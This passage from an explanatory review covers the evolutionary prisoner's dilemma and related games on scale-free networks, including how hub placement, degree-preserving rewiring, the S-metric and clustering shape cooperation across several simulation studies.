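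Direct links between hubs can therefore spread defection or protect cooperation, depending on which hubs they join. Large simulations are needed to determine which effect is stronger, but their results also conflict. Nath and colleagues found little cooperation where hubs were most interconnected, while Szabó and Fáth report that cooperation disappears if the links between hubs are removed.

### Players between the hubs

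Li and colleagues also consider two hubs that are not linked but have a neighbour in common. Call this player the go-between. The cooperating hub and its leaves cooperate, and the defecting hub has already converted its own leaves. Play then runs in a loop:

1. While the go-between defects, it earns T from the cooperating hub. That hub earns far more, so sooner or later the go-between copies it.
2. The go-between now cooperates. It earns 1 from the cooperating hub and nothing from the defecting hub, which earns T from it.
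3. Because T is more than 1, the defecting hub will not copy the go-between, but the go-between may copy the defecting hub. If it does, the loop starts again.

The defecting hub is connected to the rich cooperating hub only through the go-between, and a cooperating go-between always earns slightly less than the defecting hub. With five leaves per hub and T = 1.01, the difference is 0.01, and the go-between copies the defecting hub only about once in 1,200 rounds. Even this small difference keeps the defecting hub defecting forever, whereas it would have switched to cooperation within about nine rounds if the hubs were directly linked.

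Li and colleagues simulated this with ten go-betweens, keeping the hub sizes and the random copying among players the same. The cooperating hub's star continued to cooperate, the other star stayed almost entirely defecting, and about half of the go-betweens cooperated at any time. Without the go-betweens, cooperation had recovered completely in the defecting star. Li and colleagues built the example to explain why cooperation did worse on a type of scale-free network in which new nodes link mostly to recent arrivals. In that network, an average of over 100 intermediate nodes separated hubs with 50 or more neighbours, compared with slightly more than one in a Barabási–Albert network. At T = 2 and an average degree of 4, its share of cooperators was about half that of the Barabási–Albert network.

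Floría, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2008), in *Social Network Reciprocity as a Phase Transition in Evolutionary Cooperation*, prove that a standoff between a defecting hub and a cooperating hub can last forever with any number of go-betweens, even if the go-betweens are linked to each other. In their "Dipole Model", both hubs are linked to every go-between but not to each other. The cooperating hub also has cooperating neighbours of its own, which are not linked to the go-betweens.

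The proof compares payoffs on each side. If a cooperating go-between has c cooperating neighbours among the other go-betweens, it earns at most c + 1, counting the 1 from the cooperating hub. The defecting hub is linked to the go-between and to all c of those neighbours, so it earns at least T(c + 1). It is always ahead and never switches. On the other side, a defecting go-between with c cooperating neighbours among the others earns T(c + 1). The cooperating hub is safe if the number of its own cooperating neighbours is greater than

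T(k + 1) − Sn,

where n is the number of go-betweens and k is the largest number of links any of them has to the others. With 20 go-betweens who are not linked to each other, T = 1.5 and S = 0, two cooperating neighbours of its own are enough. If each go-between is linked to four others, the hub needs eight. With unlinked go-betweens but S = −0.5, it needs twelve, because it may lose 0.5 to each of the 20.

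When these conditions hold, every go-between can always switch in either direction, so the mixture never settles. Only the cooperating hub needs supporters.

Floría and colleagues also consider a star with extra links among its leaves, and find that a defecting hub still converts everyone. The reason is similar to the one in the dipole. The hub is linked to every player, so any cooperator who benefits one of its neighbours also gives the hub T. In the weak game, a defecting hub can lose only to a cooperating neighbour who has at least two cooperating neighbours not linked to the hub. The cooperating hub of the double star has five such neighbours. A go-between has only one, the cooperating hub, and a cooperating hub that shares all its neighbours with the defector has none.

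Small networks can be designed by hand so that a defecting hub survives. Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2009), in *Cooperative scale-free networks despite the presence of defector hubs*, found that such arrangements also arise without design in networks that grow while the game is being played. Newcomers, half of them cooperators, preferred to link to players with high payoffs. A defecting hub could thrive during growth because new cooperators kept replacing those it had converted to defection. Poncela and colleagues then stopped the growth at 4,000 nodes and let the game continue.

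Some hubs were still defecting ten million rounds later, even though most players with few neighbours had switched to cooperation within the first 10,000. The defecting hubs were linked mainly to low-degree cooperators, while cooperating hubs were linked to each other as well as to many low-degree players. Poncela and colleagues conclude that the defecting hubs survived as in the dipole, with low-degree players switching back and forth between the strategies of the defecting and cooperating hubs. Slow copying may partly explain why the defecting hubs lasted so long, since cooperators and defectors of the same degree earned almost the same when growth stopped. Defecting hubs almost never appeared at low T, but became rapidly more common as T rose.

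## Which strategy ends up on the hubs of large networks?

On a small network, the wiring determines whether a defecting hub converts its neighbours, copies a cooperating hub with a higher payoff, or defects forever. A network of thousands of players contains many different local arrangements, so researchers simulate the whole network to learn which outcome is usual. On Barabási–Albert networks, cooperators usually end up on the hubs. On networks that grow during the game, however, cooperation can be common even though many hubs defect.

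### Three games on the same networks

Santos and Pacheco published the best-known simulations in 2005. They placed 10,000 players on Barabási–Albert networks with an average degree of 4 and started with half of them as cooperators. The players played the weak prisoner's dilemma and copied one another by proportional imitation. Averaged over 100 runs for each value of T, the temptation to defect, more than 80 per cent of players cooperated in the long run, except when T was high. On regular networks, where everyone has the same number of neighbours, cooperators nearly died out if that number was large.

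A year later, Santos and colleagues added two games. In the snowdrift game, T is above 1 and S is between 0 and 1, so a player does best by defecting against a cooperator and cooperating with a defector. In the stag hunt, T is below 1 and S is below 0, so a player does best by matching its partner. The prisoner's dilemma has both the high T of the snowdrift game and the negative S of the stag hunt, so comparing the three games shows which of these harms cooperation more.

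In a well-mixed population, where everyone meets everyone, cooperators and defectors coexist in the snowdrift game. In the stag hunt, if half the players cooperate at the start, a cooperator averages (1 + S)/2 and a defector T/2, so cooperation wins only if 1 + S exceeds T. On Barabási–Albert networks, defectors disappeared from every snowdrift game that Santos and colleagues tried, and cooperators also won stag hunts they would have lost in a well-mixed population.

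In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperators prevailed at every T up to 2 as long as S was 0, but they survived only a limited fall in S. The boundary between cooperation and defection also depended far more on S than on T on scale-free networks with randomised links. This fits the star, where each defecting neighbour lowers a cooperating hub's payoff when S is negative.

The results held for populations of 100 to 100,000, although random variation made them less clear in the smallest. They also held for other copying rules, as long as players never copied a neighbour who earned less than they did and were more likely to copy a neighbour the more it out-earned them.

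*Emergence of Super Cooperation of Prisoner's Dilemma Games on Scale-Free Networks* gives less reason to expect cooperation on networks of this type. It cites earlier work in which cooperation failed to emerge on them in the full prisoner's dilemma, and reports that the long-run shares of cooperators diverge even in the weak game. The high averages from 2005 therefore apply to a favourable version of the dilemma, and individual runs may not match them.

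An average share of cooperators also doesn't show which players cooperate. Santos and colleagues state that cooperators occupied the most connected nodes, and other researchers have since tracked individual players to examine this in detail.

### Permanent cooperators, permanent defectors and switchers

In *Dynamical Organization of Cooperation in Complex Topologies* (2007), Gómez-Gardeñes, Campillo and colleagues simulated the weak prisoner's dilemma among 4,000 players with an average degree of 4. Half the players started as cooperators. The researchers waited at least 5,000 rounds, until the share of cooperators had stopped drifting, and then recorded every player's strategy for another 10,000 rounds. They repeated this for at least 1,000 combinations of network and starting strategies.

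Some players cooperated in every recorded round and some defected in every round. The rest switched back and forth, and over a wide range of T these switchers were the largest group. A permanent cooperator and a permanent defector can't be neighbours, because one would earn more and the other would eventually copy it. (Exact ties are possible only at special values of T.) Switchers therefore always separate the two groups.

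To be safe, a permanent cooperator must earn more than each of its neighbours earns while defecting. In the weak game, this means it must have more than T times as many cooperating neighbours as each defecting neighbour has. At T = 1.5, a cooperator with ten cooperating neighbours earns 10. It is safe from a defector with six cooperating neighbours, which earns 9, but not from one with seven, which earns 10.5. A defector with four neighbours can earn at most 6, so it can never convert this cooperator.

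Hubs meet this condition easily. Players with few neighbours need to support one another, for example in a ring where each earns 2 from its two cooperating neighbours. A defector linked to a ring member earns at least T because it exploits that member, so such a ring can survive only while T is below 2.

This fits the results on random networks, where degrees differ little. There, the chance of having any permanent cooperators dropped abruptly to zero at T = 2. Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2007) observed in *Robustness of cooperation in the evolutionary prisoner's dilemma on complex networks* that the few permanent cooperators left on random networks at high T did form rings. But on Barabási–Albert networks, some permanent cooperators always remained, even above T = 2.

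Permanent cooperators formed several separate clusters on random networks over a wide range of T, but on Barabási–Albert networks they always formed a single cluster, which contained the hubs. Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues found that the hubs connected groups of cooperators that would otherwise have been separate.

Many members of this cluster had no links to switchers, so they gave their neighbours a steady payoff that no defector could reduce directly. As T rose, the cluster lost its outer members first and its hubs last. The permanent defectors on these networks remained in several separate clusters until they took over completely. They gain nothing from being linked, since two defectors earn 0 from each other.

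When the temptation T was only slightly above 1, however, random networks had more permanent cooperators than Barabási–Albert networks. Barabási–Albert networks overtook them only when T reached moderate values.

### How many neighbours a permanent cooperator needs

In *Natural selection of cooperation and degree hierarchy in heterogeneous populations*, Gómez-Gardeñes, Poncela and colleagues (2008) sorted the players on Barabási–Albert networks by degree. They again used 4,000 players and S = 0.

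| T | Who cooperates permanently |
|---|---|
| 1 to 1.7 | More than 90 per cent of all players |
| 1.7 to 2 | A share that falls to about 10 per cent, as players with up to 11 neighbours become switchers |
| 2 to 2.9 | Mostly players above a certain degree, which rises with T |
| About 2.9 | Only the hubs |

Above 2.9, permanent defectors replaced switchers at about the same rate whatever their degree.

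The threshold degree rises because each loss of permanent cooperators can lead to more losses. Suppose every player has about the same proportion of cooperators among its neighbours. A permanent cooperator then needs more than T times as many neighbours as its best-connected switching neighbour. If T rises slightly, the permanent cooperators closest to this limit become switchers. They have more neighbours than the previous switchers, so they can cause players with even higher degrees to switch too. The threshold should therefore grow exponentially with T, which matched the simulations above T = 2.

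In the upper part of this range, where T is above 2 and S is 0, a defector and a cooperator together earn more than two cooperators do. The game still has the payoff order of a prisoner's dilemma, but universal cooperation no longer gives the population its highest total income, which makes this an odd setting for studying cooperation. Santos and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping T at or below 2.

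Switchers with more neighbours also tended to cooperate for longer at a time, and those just below the threshold degree cooperated longest. Hubs that switch can therefore still spend most of their time cooperating.

Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues calculated exactly how often switchers cooperate in one simple network, the dipole described earlier, where a permanently cooperating hub and a permanently defecting hub compete for go-betweens linked to both. Suppose that the go-betweens are not linked to each other and make up nearly all of the cooperating hub's neighbours. Each cooperating go-between then gives the defecting hub a payoff of T and the cooperating hub a payoff of 1, so a go-between switches to defection T times as readily as to cooperation. The two flows balance when a fraction 1/(1 + T) of the go-betweens cooperate, which is 40 per cent at T = 1.5 and still 25 per cent at T = 3.

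### When most hubs start as defectors

The simulations described so far began with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors, so about half of the hubs cooperated at the start. Poncela and colleagues (2007) varied the initial share of cooperators from 10 to 80 per cent, still placing them at random. When T was above 1.7, the number of players who cooperated permanently on Barabási–Albert networks hardly depended on this share. In every case, these players formed one cluster that included the most connected nodes.

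If only a tenth of the players cooperate at first, about nine-tenths of the hubs start as defectors. Most hubs in the final cluster must therefore have switched to cooperation during the run. Unlike the hub of an isolated star, these hubs could copy cooperating neighbours that had higher payoffs than they did.

Finding cooperators on the hubs at the end of a run therefore does not prove that the hubs' initial strategies decided the outcome, since the hubs may have cooperated because cooperation had already spread around them. To separate cause from effect, researchers have to choose the hubs' initial strategies instead of assigning them at random.

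The initial mix of strategies still affected how many players cooperated overall. Starting with more defectors left more permanent defectors and fewer switchers. On random networks, cooperation at higher T survived only if the initial share of cooperators exceeded a minimum. Barabási–Albert networks had no such minimum at the values of T where the two strategies could coexist.

Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos (2012) report in *From Local to Global Dilemmas in Social Networks* that a heterogeneous network makes the population as a whole behave as if it were playing a coordination game, even though every pair of neighbours plays a prisoner's dilemma. In a coordination game, each strategy does better as it becomes more common. On a homogeneous network, cooperators and defectors instead coexist.

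Poncela and colleagues also reduced heterogeneity gradually by letting some newcomers choose their neighbours at random as they joined the network. Cooperation declined smoothly as the share of random links grew. With even a few random links, runs occasionally had more than one cluster of permanent cooperators, so the single cluster is a feature of pure Barabási–Albert networks, not of every network with hubs. Larger networks supported more cooperation at the same average degree. Poncela and colleagues attribute this to the larger networks' biggest hubs having more neighbours.

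Changing how players judge success can stop cooperators from concentrating on the hubs, even when the network stays the same. *Emergence of Cooperation in Non-scale-free Networks* (2014) gives players a memory of earlier payoffs. With this memory, cooperators were spread over low and high degrees in much the same way as the whole population. Memory greatly increased cooperation on Barabási–Albert networks at T = 1.5, and these networks remained favourable to it. At T = 1.6 and 1.7, however, enough starting conditions on them led to full defection that random networks and small-world networks, which combine local links with a few long-distance ones, had clearly more cooperation.

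### Defectors on the hubs of growing networks

In all of these simulations, the network was complete before anyone played. Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2008), in *Complex Cooperative Networks from Evolutionary Preferential Attachment*, let the network and the strategies develop together. Their procedure was as follows:

1. Start with three cooperators, all linked to each other.
2. Add ten newcomers one by one, giving each an equal chance of being a cooperator or a defector.
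3. Link each newcomer to two existing players, choosing player i with probability proportional to 1 − ε + ε × (i's payoff in the latest round).
4. Let everyone play one round of the weak prisoner's dilemma and update by proportional imitation.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the network reaches the chosen size.

The parameter ε sets how much payoffs matter to newcomers. When it is close to 0, they choose almost at random and the network has no large hubs. When it is close to 1, a scale-free network develops, and cooperation is also most common.

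At ε = 0.99, a player who earned nothing has a weight of 0.01 and attracts hardly any links. A cooperator with ten cooperating neighbours earns 10 and has a weight of 9.91. A defector with the same neighbours earns 22 at T = 2.2 and has a weight of 21.79, so it attracts more than twice as many newcomers as the cooperator.

The defector keeps this advantage while the network grows, because newcomers replace the cooperators it converts and each conversion takes time. For example, a defecting hub with 100 neighbours, 30 of them cooperators, earns 30T, which is three-tenths of the maximum. A new cooperator with two links and no income compares itself with the hub half the time and then copies it with probability 0.3. It therefore keeps cooperating for nearly seven rounds on average, during which almost 70 more newcomers join the network.

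When the network had 1,000 players, cooperators were most common at intermediate degrees, and the higher T was, the less likely hubs were to cooperate. Poncela and colleagues explain that players of intermediate degree seldom receive new links, so strategies around them develop much as they would on a fixed network. Only the few hubs that attract most of the newcomers have a continual supply of cooperators to exploit.

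Even so, these hubs could not have formed without cooperation. If everyone defected, all payoffs would be zero, so newcomers would link to existing players at random and no hubs would form.

### What happened after growth stopped

Stopping the network's growth cuts off the supply of new cooperators, so it tests whether defecting hubs can survive without them. In the 2008 study, cooperation increased after growth stopped if T was below 2.5. Poncela and colleagues attributed this increase to cooperators occupying the high-degree nodes, as they do on static networks. When T was above 2.5, cooperation disappeared because the few remaining cooperators could not take over the hubs.

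Cooperators do not always take over every hub. In the 2009 study by Poncela and colleagues, some hubs remained defectors for a long time. At T = 2.2, among the best-connected players, those with a higher degree were less likely to cooperate, the reverse of the pattern on static Barabási–Albert networks.

As in the dipole, low-degree players that switched strategy separated the defecting hubs from richer cooperating hubs. This fits the overall structure of the networks, where players with many neighbours tended to be linked to players with few.

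To find out what sustained cooperation on these networks, Poncela and colleagues made two changes to the finished networks and let play continue:

- They shuffled the links without changing anyone's degree. Cooperation fell far below its original level, and even below that on Barabási–Albert networks.
- They kept the links and reassigned the strategies at random, with the same overall share of cooperators. Cooperation remained high.

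The networks' high cooperation therefore came mainly from their wiring and did not depend on defectors occupying the hubs. Poncela and colleagues also ran new games on a fixed network that had been grown at T = 2.1. It supported considerably more cooperation than a Barabási–Albert network.

These results show that cooperation can be common even when some hubs defect. They do not show that it can survive when every hub defects, because the networks also contained cooperating hubs. On static Barabási–Albert networks, where both kinds of hub are present at the start and no newcomers arrive, cooperators usually end up occupying the hubs.

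Poncela and colleagues compare the defecting hubs to the organisers of pyramid schemes, who profit from a stream of recruits. In their model, stopping recruitment does not always end the exploitation, because some defecting hubs have become stable by then.

The growth model also gives cooperation a favourable start, since its three founders all cooperate. Miller and Knowles (2015), in *Population Fluctuation Promotes Cooperation in Networks*, tested a version in which the population repeatedly grows and is then cut back. Cooperation flourished across a wider range of founding strategies and temptation values than in the original model. It could also emerge on random networks where players had not previously cooperated.

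### Hubs that hold whole populations

In some recent models, each node is a habitat containing many cooperators and defectors, which can move along the links to other habitats. A habitat has no single strategy, so the question is which type is in the majority there. The two types spread by reproducing and migrating instead of by imitation.

*Sharp thresholds limit the benefit of defector avoidance in cooperation on networks* (Fahimipour, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) studied the snowdrift game on 1,000 networks of 100 habitats each. Defectors moved at a constant rate, while cooperators left after defectors had exploited them three times in a row. If the habitats were linked strongly enough, cooperators became the majority in some of them, generally well-connected ones. But the most central habitats had almost equal numbers of cooperators and defectors, and the least central had defecting majorities.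 Fahimipour and colleagues prove that this pattern cannot arise in the prisoner's dilemma, because it has to develop from a stable mixture of both types within each habitat, which the prisoner's dilemma does not have in their model.

Roy, Anwar and colleagues (2026) found a stronger relationship between connections and cooperation in *Diffusion-induced instabilities promote cooperation in eco-evolutionary networks*. They modelled a group version of the dilemma on a Barabási–Albert network of 1,000 habitats with an average of ten links each. Without migration, defectors outnumbered cooperators by about five to one in every habitat. When defectors moved 100 times as fast as cooperators, cooperators became the majority in about 35 per cent of habitats, although defectors remained more numerous overall.

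The best-connected fifth of habitats were more than twice as likely to have a cooperating majority as the least-connected fifth. However, the correlation between number of links and cooperating majorities was only about 0.17, and defectors remained the majority in some hubs. Roy and colleagues explain this by showing that a habitat whose number of links falls within a certain range has two stable states, one with few cooperators and one with many. Two hubs with the same number of links can therefore end up with opposite majorities because their starting populations differed or because of small disturbances.

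## Why is the number of hubs not enough?

Networks with many hubs usually differ from those with few in other ways too, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the number of hubs. Nath and colleagues avoided this problem by rewiring networks without changing the number of hubs, and cooperation still varied widely. It is harder to tell whether the hubs' strategies determine the outcome, because the rewiring also affected the other nodes.

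### Rewiring without changing any degree

The method works on two links at a time:

1. Pick two links at random, one joining A to B and the other joining C to D.
2. Remove both.
3. Link A to C and B to D.

In a swap, each of the four players loses one neighbour and gains another, so every player's degree stays the same. Researchers normally reject a swap that would duplicate an existing link or join a player to itself. After many swaps, the network's links can be very different, but the same players are still its hubs.

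The measure that Nath and colleagues used to compare the rewired networks, the S-metric, starts from a sum defined in *Towards a Theory of Scale-Free Graphs*. For each link, multiply the degrees of the two players it joins, then add up the products:

s = Σ k_i k_j, over all links.

A link between two hubs adds far more to this sum than a link between a hub and a leaf. The S-metric is s divided by s_max, the largest sum possible for a network with the same degree sequence. It equals 1 when high-degree players are linked to each other as much as possible.

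Assortativity, written r, uses the same sum. With E links in the network,

r = [s − (½Σk²)²/E] / [½Σk³ − (½Σk²)²/E],

where the sums of k² and k³ run over all players.

For example, a network of 13 players and 12 links can have two hubs of degree 6, one player of degree 2 and ten leaves. In the first arrangement, the hubs are linked to each other. One hub is also linked to five leaves, and the other to four leaves and the player of degree 2, who is linked to the tenth leaf. The link between the hubs contributes 36 to s, and the nine links from hubs to leaves contribute 54. The player of degree 2 has a link to a hub, which contributes 12, and a link to a leaf, which contributes 2, for a total of 104.

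One swap separates the hubs. It removes the link between them and the link between the degree-2 player and its leaf, then links the degree-2 player to the first hub and the leaf to the second. Each hub now has five leaves, and the degree-2 player connects the two hubs.

| | Hubs linked directly | Hubs joined by a go-between |
|---|---|---|
| Sum s | 104 | 84 |
| S-metric | 1 | 0.81 |
| Assortativity r | −0.71 | −0.99 |

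Only s differs between the two arrangements, so the S-metric and r rise and fall together. But the first arrangement has the highest possible S-metric and a strongly negative r, because the scale for r, unlike the scale for the S-metric, allows for networks in which hubs link to themselves or to each other more than once. In *Towards a Theory of Scale-Free Graphs*, four networks with the same degree sequence have S-metrics from 0.40 to 0.98, but their r values all lie between −0.48 and −0.43.

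Brunson (2013), in *The S-metric, the Beichl-Cloteaux approximation, and preferential attachment*, also describes a version of the S-metric that subtracts the smallest possible sum, so its scale always starts at 0. The go-between arrangement would score 0 on that scale instead of 0.81. Nath and colleagues used the simpler version and could not get their networks below about 0.3, so a value of 0.4 in their results is close to the lowest they could reach.

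### Cooperation on 1,024-player networks

Nath and colleagues grew Barabási–Albert networks of 1,024 players with an average degree of 4 and rewired them to vary the S-metric. They simulated the weak prisoner's dilemma with T between 1 and 2 and averaged the results over 1,000 to 1,600 runs.

Cooperation peaked at an S-metric between 0.35 and 0.45 for every value of T. It was weakest at an S-metric of 0.99, where high-degree players were most strongly linked to each other. If links between hubs helped cooperators earn more, cooperation should have risen steadily with the S-metric.

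At T = 1.31, fewer hubs cooperated as the S-metric rose, and at high values most of them defected. The ratio of cooperating to defecting hubs peaked at an S-metric of 0.4, in the same range where overall cooperation peaked. Nath and colleagues base their claim about hubs on this overlap, and add that the network's wiring determines which strategy the hubs adopt.

The definition of a hub is broad. On a Barabási–Albert network of this size, the threshold of one standard deviation above the mean degree is roughly eight, so about 70 to 85 players count as hubs. A player with nine neighbours counts as much in the ratio as one with 60, so the largest hubs could behave differently from most hubs without changing the ratio much.

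### Do the hubs cause the outcome?

Networks with identical degree sequences had different levels of cooperation, so hub count alone cannot predict the level. But the experiment never varied the number of hubs, so it does not show that the number is irrelevant.

Other work suggests that the degree sequence still matters. Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2009), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma game in Random Scale-Free Graphs*, randomised the links of Barabási–Albert networks by the same kind of swap. Cooperation fell, but survived to higher values of T than on random networks where degrees differ little. *Degree mixing in multilayer networks impedes the evolution of cooperation* (2014) likewise reports that a scale-free network sustained cooperation under unfavourable payoffs after the removal of any tendency for players of similar degree to be linked.

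The evidence that the hubs' strategies decide the outcome is weaker. Nath and colleagues recorded both the hubs' strategies and the overall level of cooperation after play had settled down, so the hubs may have followed their neighbours instead of leading them.

The rewiring can also directly affect players who aren't hubs. In a large Barabási–Albert network with an average degree of 4, about half the players have exactly two neighbours. When the S-metric is close to 1, hubs are linked mainly to other hubs, which leaves the players with two neighbours linked mostly to each other.

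Suppose a cooperator and a defector are neighbours, and each has two neighbours in total. The cooperator earns at most 1, because one of its neighbours defects. The defector earns at least T, because one of its neighbours cooperates. The defector therefore earns more whatever the other players do, so defection can spread between players with two neighbours each, but cooperation can't.

In a network with a high S-metric, hubs tend to be linked to each other, and fewer of the other players have a hub as a neighbour that they can copy if it cooperates and earns more. This would reduce cooperation in much of the network even if every hub cooperated. Part of the link between hub strategy and total cooperation may therefore arise because the wiring affects both.

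The S-metric also doesn't fully describe how a network is wired. *Towards a Theory of Scale-Free Graphs* notes that networks with low values can have almost nothing in common except their degrees. Two of its examples have S-metrics of 0.40 and 0.45. One imitates the network an internet provider might build, with a mesh of low-degree routers at its core, while the other arranges its interior routers in a line. Nath and colleagues found the peak in networks produced by their swaps, so other networks with an S-metric of 0.4 might behave differently.

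The placement experiments in the next section avoid these problems by keeping the wiring fixed.

### Do links between hubs help or harm cooperation?

Nath and colleagues attribute the decline in cooperation at high S-metrics to the links between hubs, through which one defecting hub can convert the others. Santos and Pacheco had reached the opposite conclusion in 2005. When they removed the links between hubs from Barabási–Albert networks, cooperation fell considerably, although it remained higher than on networks without hubs. Randomising the wiring also reduced cooperation.

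To examine why the number of hubs is not enough, Poncela and colleagues rewired networks of 4,000 players with an average degree of 4 and ran 1,000 simulations for each value of T. On the original networks, the permanent cooperators formed a single cluster held together by hubs. After rewiring, some runs had several separate clusters. Cooperators in these clusters had fewer cooperating neighbours to support them and were more exposed to players who switched between strategies.

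There were also surprisingly few permanent cooperators, fewer than on random networks without large hubs. Between T = 1.2 and T = 1.9, most players kept switching between cooperation and defection, and these players accounted for most of the cooperation. Hubs were still more likely to cooperate than players with fewer neighbours, but this was not enough to preserve the original level of cooperation in the rest of the network.

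Results from Li and colleagues' structured networks, where long chains of low-degree players separate the hubs, support the same conclusion. Up to T = 1.4, everyone cooperated on both these and Barabási–Albert networks. At higher T, cooperation fell much faster where the hubs were far apart. With an average degree of 8 and T = 2, it disappeared on the structured networks, while about 40 per cent of players still cooperated on the Barabási–Albert networks.

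Other studies have also found that links between hubs can reduce cooperation. *Restricted connections among distinguished players support cooperation* (2008) describes earlier simulations of the prisoner's dilemma in which linking the hubs of scale-free networks more closely reduced cooperation. Separating the hubs increased cooperation when the temptation to defect was very high, because isolated cooperating hubs could keep their initial strategy, but reduced it when temptation was moderate and copying was more random. *Effect of the degree correlation in public goods game on scale-free networks* (Rong and Wu, 2009) found that linking players of similar degree also inhibited cooperation in a group version of the dilemma.

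These results conflict less than they seem, because the studies changed the networks in opposite directions. Santos and Pacheco removed links between hubs from a standard Barabási–Albert network. The highest S-metrics in the 2021 study come from adding such links. If cooperation peaks near the standard network's S-metric, both changes should reduce it.

Nath and colleagues do not report the S-metric of their networks before rewiring. For comparison, *Towards a Theory of Scale-Free Graphs* reports simulations of 100,000 networks of 1,000 nodes grown by preferential attachment. Every S-metric was above 0.5, and most were between 0.6 and 0.9. These values are well above the peak.

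However, the S-metric depends on how many links each player has. With more links, hubs can connect to many more of the other high-degree players in the arrangement that gives s_max, so the same growth process can produce a lower S-metric. A rough calculation from the expected degrees of a Barabási–Albert network with 1,024 players and an average degree of 4 gives an S-metric between about 0.35 and 0.5, which is in or near the range where cooperation peaked.

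The game results also support the lower estimate. If ordinary Barabási–Albert networks with this average degree had S-metrics of 0.6 to 0.9, the 2021 results would imply that cooperation does poorly on them. But Santos and Pacheco found high cooperation on such networks over most of the same range of T. Measuring the S-metric of the unrewired networks would show which estimate is right.

An intermediate optimum in the number of links between hubs would also fit the earlier calculations for pairs of hubs, in which a cooperating hub needed supporters that the defecting hub couldn't reach. When rewiring preserves degrees, each new link between hubs replaces a link to a player who might have been such a supporter. A few links between hubs let cooperation spread from one hub's followers to another's, but with too many, the hubs' neighbours are mostly other hubs, and a defecting hub earns from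 the same cooperators as its rivals.

*Restricted connections among distinguished players support cooperation* found a similar optimum without a scale-free network. Its players occupied a regular grid, and one type, called "distinguished" players, sometimes received temporary long-range links to each other. Cooperation was most common when these links were rare but not absent.

The S-metric probably does not explain the whole effect of randomising the wiring. *Enhancement of cooperation in highly clustered scale-free networks* (Assenza, Gómez-Gardeñes and Latora, 2008) reports assortativity close to zero on ordinary Barabási–Albert networks with an average degree of about 6. The random swaps used by Poncela and colleagues also remove correlations between neighbours' degrees. If assortativity is close to zero before and after the swaps, the S-metric can hardly have changed, but cooperation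 still fell. Poncela and colleagues attribute the fall to the loss of a pattern created as the network grew, in which the oldest players are the best connected and are linked to one another. A single measure of the whole network may not reflect this pattern.

### Triangles around the hubs

Rewiring can also change how many triangles a network contains. A player's clustering coefficient is the share of possible links among its neighbours that exist. Four neighbours can have six links among them, so the coefficient is 0.5 if three exist.

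Nath and colleagues found no sign that clustering promoted cooperation. The average clustering coefficient of the cooperating hubs rose steadily as the S-metric increased to 0.99, where cooperation was lowest. Cooperators with a clustering coefficient of zero were most common at an S-metric of 0.4. They conclude that cooperation may not depend on clustering when the degree sequence is fixed.

But linking the hubs to each other also creates triangles among them, so this experiment cannot separate any benefit of the triangles from the effects of connecting the hubs and removing their low-degree neighbours.

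Assenza and colleagues varied clustering while keeping the degree distribution the same and assortativity close to zero. They grew networks of 5,000 players in which each newcomer made three links. The first link followed preferential attachment. Each of the other two had an adjustable probability of going to a neighbour of the player the newcomer had just joined, which closed a triangle. Raising this probability increased the average clustering coefficient from nearly 0 to 0.65.

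On the most clustered networks, almost everyone cooperated up to T = 2, while on networks without clustering, cooperation declined steadily as T rose. But between T = 2 and T = 2.5, cooperation collapsed on the highly clustered networks. The less clustered networks lost their last cooperators more gradually.

Links between a hub's neighbours make them less dependent on it. Suppose a defecting hub has 20 cooperating neighbours and T = 1.5, so it earns 30. A neighbour with no other links earns 0 and is certain to copy the hub. A neighbour that is also linked to one of the other 19 earns 1 and compares itself with the hub only half the time, so its chance of copying the hub in that round is about 0.48. Linked neighbours can keep supporting each other for a while, which gives the hub time to return to cooperation.

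The same links may explain the sudden collapse. On networks with little clustering, defection spreads first among players with few neighbours and reaches the hubs last. On highly clustered networks, Assenza and colleagues found that once defectors invaded, they spread among players of all degrees, including hubs.

Nath and colleagues object that this experiment preserved the degree distribution but probably not the exact degree sequence. That weakens the comparison, but the results were averaged over 1,000 runs, each on a new network, so chance differences between sequences are unlikely to explain such a large effect. The two studies also tested different changes, since one added triangles without linking players of similar degree more often, while the other increased clustering around hubs by linking high-degree players together.

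In group games, triangles give a hub extra payoff. Rong, Yang and Wang (2010), in *Feedback reciprocity mechanism promotes the cooperation of highly clustered scale-free networks*, used the same kind of network for a public goods game. Each player formed a group with its neighbours, and cooperators divided a fixed contribution among all the groups they belonged to. If two of a hub's neighbours are linked, a contribution from one also reaches the hub through the other's group. When clustering was high, cooperation survived with a smaller return on contributions. The two-player game lacks this extra payoff because a player earns only from its direct neighbours.

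High clustering does not guarantee cooperation. The structured networks of Li and colleagues have a clustering coefficient of about 0.83, higher than any that Assenza and colleagues tried, but their triangles do not bring the hubs closer together. These networks sustained less cooperation than Barabási–Albert networks, which have hardly any clustering.

### Communities joined by their hubs

In *Establishing social cooperation* (2017), Cooper, Lewis-Pye and colleagues designed a network in which hubs have both separate followers and links to other hubs. They first tested networks grown by preferential attachment, with 30,000 players, an average degree of about 8 and T = 1.7. Runs under identical conditions fell into two groups, one with cooperation well above the average and the other well below it. Cooperation was highest at an average degree of 4, the value in most earlier studies, and fell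 rapidly as the average degree increased.

Their alternative network grows as follows:

1. The first player is a hub and starts a community.
2. Each newcomer either starts another community as its hub or joins an existing one. The probability of starting a community when s players are already present is 1/[ln(s + e)]^a, where e is about 2.718 and a is adjustable.
3. A new hub makes links to earlier hubs, chosen at random. In the main simulations it makes eight.
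4. Any other newcomer joins a randomly chosen community and makes four links within it, preferring well-connected members.

Nearly everyone cooperated in nearly every run when a = 1.2, T = 1.7 and the average degree was slightly above 8. The result held over a wide range of network sizes and average degrees. Direct links between hubs are therefore compatible with very high cooperation when each hub also has its own community.

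The parameter a changes the number of hubs. When the network has 10,000 players, the next newcomer has about an 11 per cent chance of becoming a hub at a = 1, but only about 1 per cent at a = 2. Cooperation remained high throughout this range, so a large change in the number of hubs can leave it almost unaffected. Cooperation fell when a was well below 1, which makes hubs more common and communities smaller. At a = 0, every newcomer is called a hub, and the network is an ordinary random one. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the number of hubs, because a also changes the hubs' degrees and the sizes of their communities.

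Cooper and colleagues doubt that clustering alone explains their results, although their networks had roughly 100 times more clustering than networks grown by preferential attachment. In the preferential-attachment networks, increasing the average degree raised clustering but usually reduced cooperation. Other networks with similar or higher clustering had not produced as much cooperation as theirs.

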